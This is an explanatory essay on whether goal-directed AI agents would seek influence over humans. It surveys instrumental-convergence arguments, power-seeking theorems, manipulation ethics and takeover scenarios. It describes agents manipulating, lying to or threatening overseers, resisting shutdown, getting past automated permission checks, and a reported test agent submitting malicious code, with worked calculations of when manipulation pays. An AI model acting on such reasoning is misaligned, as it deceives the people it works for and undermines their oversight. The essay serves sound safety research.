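# Whether goal-directed AI agents would seek influence over human behaviour

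## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, have long asked whether goal-directed AI agents would seek influence over human behaviour. People own the money and computers that an agent needs, they grant or refuse permissions, and they can switch the agent off. An agent with almost any goal might therefore gain by changing what people do. The question began with thought experiments, but it now also concerns working systems, such as software that chooses what people see online and agents built on language models that write code and send messages for their users.

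### One approval, several routes

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a fault in its payment system. The fault lies in a free code library, and the volunteer who maintains the library has never heard of the company. The agent writes a sound repair, but the repair enters the library only if the volunteer approves it. The agent could go on in several ways:

- It could explain the fault, attach test results and answer the volunteer's questions.
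- It could offer to fix ten other reported faults in return for a prompt review.
- It could open accounts under invented names and have each of them praise the repair.
- It could threaten to publish a security hole in the library unless the volunteer approves by Friday.
- It could leave the volunteer alone, copy the library and install the repaired copy.

Agents already work in settings like this one. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that an agent being tested had submitted malicious code to a real public project.

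*Influence* is any change an agent causes in what people believe, want or do, whether the means are fair or unfair. The explanation, the offer, the invented admirers and the threat are all attempts at influence. Copying the library is not, and an agent that can get around the volunteer so easily has little to gain from trying to influence them.

The explanation is *rational persuasion*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it by its process. The persuader is open about their aim, gives relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. The volunteer can read the test results, find a mistake and refuse.

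The offer to fix ten other faults is *trade*, and the threat is *coercion*. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual distinction, which is that an offer is a proposal to make someone better off for complying and a threat is a proposal to make them worse off for refusing. Applying it requires a baseline for "better off" and "worse off". If the agent has sent the volunteer fifty junk reports every morning for a month and now proposes to stop in exchange for approval, the proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the agent ought to behave. Robert Nozick discussed the same problem in 1969, using the example of a slave owner who proposes to skip the next day's beating, and argued that the right baseline is the course of events the recipient prefers. The volunteer prefers a quiet inbox, so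 on Nozick's view the proposal is a threat. Some philosophers hold that even a real offer can coerce, as when an employer offers a worker a badly paid job while blocking them from every other one, and for that reason only a *fair* offer belongs with honest argument.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons or fair offers. The invented admirers are a clear example. This definition is close to one Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each family has trouble with ordinary examples. If manipulation must be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not count, since the target can see what is going on. If every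 non-rational influence counts, then dressing up for an interview is manipulation, and so is showing people graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. Rudinow's either-or definition covers more of the clear cases but does not explain what deception and the exploitation of a weakness have in common.

Deception is one form of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate someone with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Coercion differs from manipulation because it leaves the victim's reasoning intact. The victim understands the situation correctly and chooses the only acceptable option left.

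### Goals, and the means that many goals share

A *goal-directed agent* is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used nearly the same definition. He added that his argument did not depend on how the system worked internally, so neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms would all face the same pressures.

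An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. In the library case, the volunteer's approval is an instrumental goal, so if the fault disappeared overnight, the agent would have no reason to write to the volunteer. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot whose final goal is to fetch coffee. To succeed, it must get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready.

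Nobody gave the robot the goal of staying switched on. Omohundro had built a general argument on this kind of observation. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, listed "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Such systems would

- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals and act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory
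- protect their goals from modification, and their measures of success from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example in the lecture was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

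In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering and gave the idea its standard name and form. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals. Bostrom wrote that attaining certain instrumental values would help agents with many different final goals, in many different situations, and inferred that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The thesis therefore combines a claim about what is useful to agents with a claim about what they are likely to do, and critics have mostly attacked the inference from the first to the second. Bostrom supported that inference by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

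He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since trouble with the tax office gets in the way of most other plans, but nobody feels an urge to do it. The thesis requires only that agents have this sort of practical reason, not a survival instinct or a lust for power.

Bostrom discussed five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Neither his list nor Omohundro's includes influence over people as a separate goal, but in both writers' work it is mostly a means to the listed goals. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, named five ways for a system to get resources that others hold: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Bostrom noted that an agent might rewrite its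 own goals so that possible partners would trust it to keep a bargain, which would change what those partners believe and do. How convergent influence is therefore depends on how often pursuing the listed goals involves other people.

### Reward, horizon and engagement

Most of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than being written by hand. *Reward* is the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries actions and comes to repeat those that earn more reward. The reward can be points in a game, or it can come from people. Chatbot developers, for example, collect human ratings of answers, fit a model that predicts the ratings, and train the chatbot to give answers for which the model predicts high ratings.

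A system's *horizon* is the number of steps over which its reward is counted. Suppose a video service earns reward for minutes watched and can choose between two sets of videos. The first holds a viewer for 50 minutes every day. The second holds the viewer for only 30 minutes today but builds a habit worth 70 minutes on each later day. With a horizon of one day, the first set earns more reward, 50 minutes to 30. With a horizon of three days, the habit-forming set earns more, 170 to 150. Carroll and colleagues point out that no single recommendation can make someone addicted, but a capable system with a long horizon could do so over many steps.

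The video service in this example is a *recommender system*, software that selects and orders what each user sees. *Engagement* is measured user activity, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, and is a common source of reward for such systems. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system that serves the user.

### Side effect, trained tendency or plan

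Almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, as Carroll and colleagues observe. Influencing people is therefore no evidence that a system seeks to do so. A news site that lists stories by date changes what its readers believe, but this change is a *side effect*, because the order of the stories does not depend on it.

A *trained tendency* is a habit that a system acquires in training. A recommender may learn that posts with angry or sensational wording get more clicks, and rank them higher, without predicting how they will affect readers' moods. Carroll and colleagues think this has plausibly helped angry content spread on social media, though they add that the way people share posts, and supply and demand, may explain much of the spread. Such habits can also come from imitation rather than reward. Novels and internet text contain plenty of manipulation, which a language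 model can learn to copy.

The reward alone does not determine which habit a system will learn. Ward and colleagues describe a toy recommender that earns one point whenever the user watches. The user likes either comedy or drama, and will watch anything that fits this taste or is addictive. The system can earn every point either by always matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive material. A system trained only on the points could learn either strategy.

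An agent influences someone by *plan* when it acts because it expects the person to change and the change to serve its goal. In Ward and colleagues' test for this, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want it if the car were certain to be wrecked anyway, so the damage to the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

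In the library example, if the volunteer were certain to approve the repair on Monday whatever the agent did, an agent that created false admirers to get the approval would stop creating them, while one that flatters by habit would go on flattering. Using the test requires no claim about consciousness, which is a large part of its appeal for studying machines. But observed behaviour reliably shows an agent's reasons only if the agent adapts well whenever its circumstances change, as Ward and colleagues' proof assumes. An agent that flatters to get approval but plans badly may go on flattering when approval is certain, and so be mistaken for one that flatters by habit.

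This difference matters for predicting a system's later behaviour, because a habit tends to appear in situations like those in training, while an agent that plans may find a new way to influence people in an unfamiliar situation.

### How to read the size of an effect

Experiments on influence compare people who received some treatment, such as a chat with an AI system, with similar people who did not. Researchers often report changes of opinion in *standard deviations* (SD), which measure how widely answers are spread and let readers compare studies that used different scales. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their answers have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.1 SD is a move of 2.5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 54% of it, and an effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person above about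 69%.

Researchers usually measure effects on actions, such as voting or signing a petition, in *percentage points*, the unit for the difference between two percentages. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other sign, the effect is five percentage points, or one extra signature for every twenty people. The same result is also a 50% increase, which sounds much larger.

### Three questions for the evidence

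An incentive to influence people can exist without any system acting on it. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system may fail to act on the incentive because it had too little data or training, because it lacks the capacity, or because its training settled on a strategy that was good enough. In the library case, creating false admirers might well speed up the approval, but a particular agent might still never do it.

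Trying to influence people is also different from succeeding. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with a language model or, for comparison, read information cards. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured how much participants' beliefs and actions changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change. The measured change includes the effect of honest arguments, so it cannot show how well the manipulation alone worked, but the finding is reason enough not to infer success from the number of attempts.

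We need evidence on three separate questions: whether influence over people is useful to an AI agent, whether the agent would pursue it, and whether the attempt would work.

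## Why influence over people would help most goals

The case for thinking that influence would be useful to an AI agent rests on four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that it has not yet achieved.
2. What people do affects its chance of achieving that goal.
3. The agent can change what people do.
4. The change is worth more to the goal than it costs, counting the risk that people notice and react.

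If all four premises hold, influence over people is a useful instrumental goal for the agent. None of the premises is about what the final goal is, so they could be true of both an agent looking for a cancer drug and an agent trying to win chess tournaments. The premises only show that influence would be useful. Whether an agent would seek it is a separate question, with its own theorems and philosophical objections.

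### What people control

An agent's success can depend on people in at least five ways, and each gives it a separate reason to care what they do.

People control resources that can help an agent reach its goal. Suppose a university uses an agent to search for better battery materials. The agent runs on a shared computer cluster, and a committee divides its computing hours among projects every month. With more hours, the agent can test more materials, so its results depend partly on what the committee members think of the project.

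People can also do physical work for AI agents, most of which have no bodies. A marketplace called RentAHuman lets agents hire people for jobs that need one. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported in February 2026 that an agent helping to run a convention had noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more, which is a form of influence by trade. The site had more than 11,000 job ads at the time, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises over 787,000 profiles, though these measure supply and are little evidence of demand. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, called the service's success symbolic for now.

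Permissions are a third thing that people control. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Users are stricter about the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Perfect persuasion would therefore raise the chance of approval by three percentage points for an average permission request and by 39 for an average plan. An agent would usually have more to gain by influencing how people judge its plans, although the few requests that users refuse may be the ones that matter most to a task.

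In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for many users. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, so users no longer approve each action. This removes one reason for an agent to influence the user, but gives it a reason to get past the check.

Finally, people can correct an agent or switch it off. Suppose a retailer sets an agent to raise sales over a year. After two months the finance director, worried about complaints, considers halting the agent or changing its target from sales to profit. Either decision would prevent most of the sales the agent expected to make. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalises this to any goal that takes time and requires the agent to keep running with its goal unchanged. If people intervene with probability *v*, and an intervention reduces what the agent achieves by *L* on average, then the possibility of intervention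 lowers what the agent can expect to achieve by *v* × *L*. Anything that makes people less willing to intervene reduces that loss.

Clark states that the result depends on the agent seeing nothing useful in being corrected. An agent that expects its overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make can gain from their interventions. If the retailer's agent thinks it may have misunderstood what the company wants, it has a reason to keep the finance director well informed and free to decide.

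An agent with a good final goal would still have an incentive to influence people. If it aimed at human welfare, killing people would defeat its purpose, but steering the few people who oversee it could serve that purpose. Clark estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ roughly 20,000 people, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Suppose the agent's goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a harm only to the person manipulated. Even if manipulation destroyed all of an overseer's welfare, manipulating all 20,000 would reduce the total by only about 2.5 millionths, which a modest improvement elsewhere would outweigh.

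That calculation applies only to an agent whose work could affect welfare on the scale of the whole population. It also fails if the agent's goal forbids manipulation outright or counts people's say in how they are governed as part of their welfare. Clark's headcount is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Steering, bargaining and threatening

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short reference entry *User manipulation* applies the argument to the programmers and users of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. If any of an AGI's goals depends partly on what its programmers or users do, then by default it has "an instrumental incentive to optimize the programmers/users". Optimising people here means choosing words and actions for their effect on what those people do.

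Yudkowsky gives two cases. In the first, an AGI that wants to improve itself also wants its programmers not to interfere. In the second, an AGI that follows its user's instructions will expect to succeed more often when the instructions are easier, so it has a reason to steer the user towards easy ones. For instance, an agent that has to check all of a company's suppliers might talk its user into settling for the ten largest. The agent has this incentive even though it is only trying to do as it is told. Yudkowsky's entry offers a few sentences of reasoning and no experiments, and its qualifications ("by default", "unless otherwise averted") allow for designs that remove the incentive.

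Bostrom treated influence as a strategic skill in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that he thought would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which would help the AI escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it wanted. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technological research and making money. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI would not need all six at the start, because one that was good at AI research could build its own social skills.

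In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI has a covert phase in which it makes long-term plans, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes human control. Social manipulation would be most useful during this phase. When the AI later acts openly, it might begin by killing people to remove opposition, which would leave nobody to persuade. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. If Davis is right, even a very intelligent AI might be only moderately good at getting people to do what it wants.

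An agent can also influence people through promises and threats, but only if they believe it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) illustrate the difficulty with a two-step game in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. Alice first chooses to play Nice or Mean, and the AGI then decides whether to give her the reward it promised for playing Nice. Suppose that Nice is worth 10 to the AGI and giving the reward reduces this by 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI already has its 10 and would only lose by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, so the AGI gets nothing when it could have had 7. Threats fail for the same reason, since punishing Alice after she has played Mean uses up resources and gains the AGI nothing.

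Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI could solve this by visibly changing its own goals so that it would hate to break its word. A reputation for honesty partly serves the same purpose when the parties meet repeatedly. Similar changes would help in bargaining. If two parties must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly cannot bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such parties would both leave with nothing. Miller and colleagues expect that many kinds of AGI would want to make such changes believable, and that an AGI would do better still if it could convince others of a change it had not made.

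An agent can benefit from lying even when everyone knows that it lies. In another of their games, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if unsure which it is. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak. The AGI therefore loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AGI lies, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids the fields. If a destroyed castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, the truthful AGI loses 50 on average and the lying one loses 10.

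### Weighing the gain against the risk

An agent has to set these gains against what they cost. Influence pays when

> gain in the chance of success × value of success > effort + chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to an agent and that manipulating a certain manager would raise its chance of success by 0.3. The expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The effort is a loss of 5 to the agent, and if people find out, they take away its permissions, which is a further loss of 100. With a detection chance of 0.2, the expected loss is 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25, so the agent benefits from the manipulation. The expected loss equals the gain at a detection chance of 0.25 and exceeds it above that, reaching 35 at 0.3.

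Clark uses a fuller formula of the same shape to compare each way of dealing with human control against simply accepting it. The net benefit of an attempt is *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*):

- *q* is the chance that the attempt works
- Δ is the part of the expected loss from human intervention that success would remove
- *c* is the cost of trying
- *p* is the chance that the attempt provokes an intervention
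- *d′* − *d* is how much worse a provoked intervention would be than the ordinary risk of one.

An attempt can also fail without anyone noticing, and Clark expects slow campaigns of influence to usually fail this way. Because Δ cannot exceed the expected loss from intervention, an agent that people are unlikely to stop has little to gain. If the chance of an intervention is 0.04 and the agent would lose 100 from it, the agent can recover at most 4, which is less than the effort of 5 in the illustration. Clark leaves open which response an agent would choose, since nobody has measured these quantities.

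Both formulas leave out any dislike the agent may have of the methods it would use. In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that an agent with some incentive to seek power may still not seek it, because its other motives and options also matter. He gives the example of an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run under a new identity. Her choice also depends on how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught and how happy she is in her present job. In the illustration, if the agent's dislike of manipulating people were worth 10, the total weighing against manipulation would be 35 at a detection chance of 0.2, and the agent would leave the manager alone.

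### When the argument weakens

The table shows the illustration with different figures. Unless it gives another value, success is worth 100, the gain in the chance of success is 0.3, the effort is 5, the chance of detection is 0.2 and the loss is 100.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, as above | 30 | 25 | +5 |
| The goal is small, and success is worth 10 | 3 | 25 | −22 |
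| A route that avoids people works nearly as well, so manipulation adds only 0.05 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| The agent can do most of the human work itself, so manipulation adds only 0.1 | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| An honest request adds 0.25 and carries no penalty | 25 | 5 | +20 |

The scale of the goal matters most for the dangerous versions of the argument. For these versions to hold, the agent's final goal must be large enough to use a large amount of influence, and the agent must keep pursuing influence even when that leads to extreme outcomes. An agent whose goal is to book a train ticket, follow certain rules of conduct, or remain under human control has no use for the trust of a whole government.

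Time limits have a similar effect. Carlsmith notes that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to acquire and use extra computing power, and winning someone's trust can take even longer. But he also expects companies to want agents for longer jobs, such as helping a business grow over five years. Training an agent on small tasks also doesn't guarantee that its goals will be small, just as evolving in small groups didn't keep some humans from trying to change the whole world.

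An agent with a small goal can still have reason to tell a small lie. Suppose success is worth 10 to the agent, writing one false message takes effort equivalent to 0.5, and being caught would only lose it the task, a further loss of 10. If the lie raises the chance of success by 0.3 and the chance of being caught is 0.2, the agent expects to gain 3 and lose 2.5. A short horizon can make lying more attractive, because an agent that cares only about today loses nothing if people stop trusting it tomorrow.

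The gain from influence also depends on the agent's best alternative. Most of the gain disappears when the agent can reach its goal without people's cooperation, as it could by copying the volunteer's code library. Acting without their cooperation is not necessarily safer for people, since it might involve breaking into a computer.

An agent that can make honest requests has less reason to manipulate people, but it still has as much reason to influence them. People who discover that an agent gave them good reasons have no cause to punish it, so the calculation for an honest request has no term for detection. In the table, the honest request scores 20 and manipulation scores 5, even though the honest request is less likely to work. Manipulation scores higher when the person would refuse if they knew the facts. An agent therefore has most to gain from manipulation when its goal conflicts with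 what the people around it want.

An agent that could replace human labour would need people less. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI that begins by hiring people for small, separate tasks, none of which looks suspicious, and later builds its own supply chains and factories. The page predicts that such an AI would want direct control and would therefore favour plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. On this view, the AI would need influence over people only temporarily. Miller and colleagues similarly hold that an AGI far more powerful than everyone else would not have to worry about how others treated it.

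Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people trying to seize power could use AI systems to develop new weapons without human workers, who might otherwise alert the public. An AI agent acting for itself would likewise have no workers to recruit or keep quiet.

However, the five human roles may not all disappear at once. An agent that no longer needs anyone to carry boxes or approve commands may still run on computers that a few people can switch off, which would give it a strong reason to influence those few. Trying to influence people may also become less risky, because an agent that depends less on them loses less if they stop cooperating, and a more capable agent may be harder to catch. Clark adds that successful influence can make overseers less likely to notice a later attempt and less severe when they do, so an attempt that would not be worthwhile today might become so after a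 period of quiet persuasion.

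## Whether a useful means becomes a likely pursuit

Whether an agent would seek influence depends partly on its goals, and nobody knows what goals future agents will have. Several researchers have therefore asked how much an observer could predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Their results concern power in general, which includes influence over people.

### Counting reward functions

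In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied reinforcement learning agents in a simplified world with a finite number of states, where an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. Reward that lies *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 has a long horizon. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that earns the highest possible total of discounted reward.

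They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to earn reward from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

> power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (highest total reward obtainable from the state − reward for the state itself)

Subtracting the current state's reward leaves only the reward the agent can still affect, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent switched off for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has a power of 3/4.

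For example, suppose that with the cooperation of the volunteer who maintains a code library, an agent could get a fault repaired, the faulty feature removed, or the whole library redesigned. Without the volunteer, it could only make a private copy. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four outcomes, and in 18 of them the outcome the agent values most requires cooperation.

Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to define "most reward functions". Because there are infinitely many, they sort reward functions into families whose members assign the same numbers to the states in different orders. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every family, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its opposite. Their theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If the first part contains a copy of all the options in the second, with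 the states relabelled, then the action that leads to the first part is optimal for most reward functions.

A related result is that if an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Being off is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually gives it many states to choose from. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most ways of scoring the game, including many that are nothing like the real score.

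This gives an agent a reason to care about anyone who can switch it off. It doesn't show that influencing that person is the best response, since the agent might copy itself to another computer instead. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet in dealings with people. The options an agent gains by winning someone over must include a copy of the options it loses. An agent that lies to the volunteer may lose the chance to work with every other maintainer who hears about the lie. The agent must also look ahead. If γ is 0 and the states' rewards all follow the same distribution, it is just as likely to move towards fewer options as towards more.

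The position with more power is not always the best choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a position with a power of 3/4 and another with a power of 2/3. The more powerful position has only a 1/3 chance of being optimal, because most reward functions make the other route better. Similarly, an agent that needs one person's signature may have no reason to befriend everyone else in the office first.

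Turner and colleagues add that trained systems rarely act optimally. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some reward functions in a family are more likely to occur than others. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic settings, but say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Drawing goals at random

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models agents facing a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, without assuming that agents collect reward step by step. Each agent assigns a value to every outcome and chooses whatever gives it the highest value on average. To represent an observer's ignorance, Tarsney draws these values at random under three conditions. Swapping values between outcomes must not change the probability of drawing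 that set of values, the draw must not rule out any pattern of values, and the chance that an agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose some measure ranks one option above another. The measure is

- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher option
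- *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to do so
- *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to do so.

In Tarsney's model, an agent is powerful if it has a wide choice over how likely each outcome will be. He gives four precise definitions of "wide", and how strongly random agents converge on power depends on which definition is used.

| What makes one position more powerful than another | Strength of convergence |
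|---|---|
| It offers everything the other offers, and more | Strict |
| It extends what the other offers in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and more | Weak |
| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

One position extends another "in every direction" if an agent in the stronger position can take any set of outcome probabilities available in the weaker one and shift a little probability towards whichever outcome it prefers. Money roughly extends an agent's position in this way, and so would a loyal assistant who helps with anything. The trust of a single code maintainer is more specialised, because it may add some options but doesn't benefit an agent that wants none of them.

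Any agent with goals would accept at least a small risk to reach a position that expands its options in every direction. Information also fits the framework, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can still do whatever it would have done without knowing it. By this reasoning, a rational agent is never worse off for finding out what people want and fear, as long as it gives up nothing to do so. This is a modest form of convergence, but an agent could later use that knowledge to influence people.

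Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still be convergent. To put his proof in terms of people, suppose a committee will adopt one of four proposals and an agent has time to win over one member. The deputy can veto any one proposal, leaving the other three equally likely. The chair can raise one proposal's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

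An agent that values one proposal at 0 and the others at 1 should win over the deputy, which gives it an average value of 1, compared with 5/6 if it wins over the chair. An agent that values one proposal at 1 and the others at 0 should win over the chair, for an average value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney's conditions allow a draw in which nearly all agents resemble the first, and another in which nearly all resemble the second. Working out which member gives an agent more power therefore requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

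An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goals, no position is worth more to it, and a position close to absolute power is worth nearly as much. Tarsney expects most agents that could reach such a position to be tempted by it, unless they are already well placed or reaching it would require very large sacrifices. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, convergence may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do.

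However, what counts as near-absolute power depends on the decision. Suppose an agent cares only about whether a reviewer accepts its work, rejects it or asks for changes. Complete influence over the reviewer would give the agent control of everything it cares about. Tarsney's more predictive case can therefore apply to an agent that couldn't rule the world, though complete influence over even one person is rare.

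### How costs change the odds

Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when the attempt might fail and requires some sacrifice. If the values of the four outcomes in the library illustration are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of the three cooperative outcomes has a 3/4 chance of beating the private copy, which matches the count of 18 in 24 rankings.

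Now suppose that winning the volunteer's cooperation costs the agent *c*, measured on the same scale. If the best cooperative outcome is worth *m*, cooperation is the better choice when the private copy is worth less than *m* − *c*. Averaging over the possible values of *m* gives

> chance that cooperation is better = ∫ from *c* to 1 of (*m* − *c*) × 3*m*² d*m* = 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

| Cost of winning cooperation | Chance that cooperation is the better choice |
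|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

A penalty of 0.25 on the option with more choice is enough to remove the bias. The best of three outcomes is worth 0.75 on average and a single outcome 0.5, so the penalty cancels the average gain from having more choice.

Uncertain success has the same effect as a higher cost. If an attempt works with probability *q* and the agent can still make its private copy when the attempt fails, then *c*/*q* replaces *c* in the formula. An attempt that costs 0.1 and works 40% of the time is as attractive as one that costs 0.25 and always works, so it too is worth making in only about half of cases.

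Adding more options helps less than one might expect. If cooperation opened 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be the better choice 99% of the time if it had no downside, but only 49% of the time if it lowered the value of each of those outcomes by 0.5. The spread of the agent's values also matters. If every outcome were worth between 0.9 and 1 to the agent, a reduction of 0.1 would be enough to make cooperation never worthwhile.

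The uniform draw is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why we can predict little from a bias towards influence until we know what an agent must give up to gain it. Clark also concedes that the size of the bias is an open question.

### From useful to catastrophic

The best-known argument that uses instrumental convergence comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It has six premises about the period up to 2070:

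1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with suitable goals than agents with unsuitable goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the unsuitable agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
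6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for premises 3 and 4 depends on a much stronger version of instrumental convergence than its defenders have established. He calls the two halves of Bostrom's thesis *Goal Realization* (certain things would help with a wide range of goals) and *Goal Pursuit* (many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things). He adds *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that agents would pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

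Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money and some power, but few do so in ways that greatly harm others, and very few want to rule the world.

The same steps apply to influence over people. The volunteer's approval would help the agent, which is an instance of Goal Realization. If the agent explains its repair to get that approval, its behaviour is an instance of Goal Pursuit. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require an agent to seek enough influence to take away people's control over their future. Evidence that agents write persuasive messages would support Goal Pursuit but provide almost no support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

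Defenders often reply that training could produce agents with badly wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in small ways. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he thinks large errors are less likely in language models, which have learned from text about nearly every human concern. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

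The good moral reasons a language model gives in conversation are weak evidence about what an agent would do, because a model can act against those reasons during a task. The agent that submitted malicious code to a public project during AISI's tests in July 2026 also ran on a language model.

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems. He first argues that an agent that avoids shutdown is dangerous if it already has a dangerous goal, but that the theorems don't show it would have one. Under the theorems' definition, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help people or save the whales. Likewise, an agent could gain influence over doctors by giving them reliable advice, and use that influence only to improve their patients' treatment.

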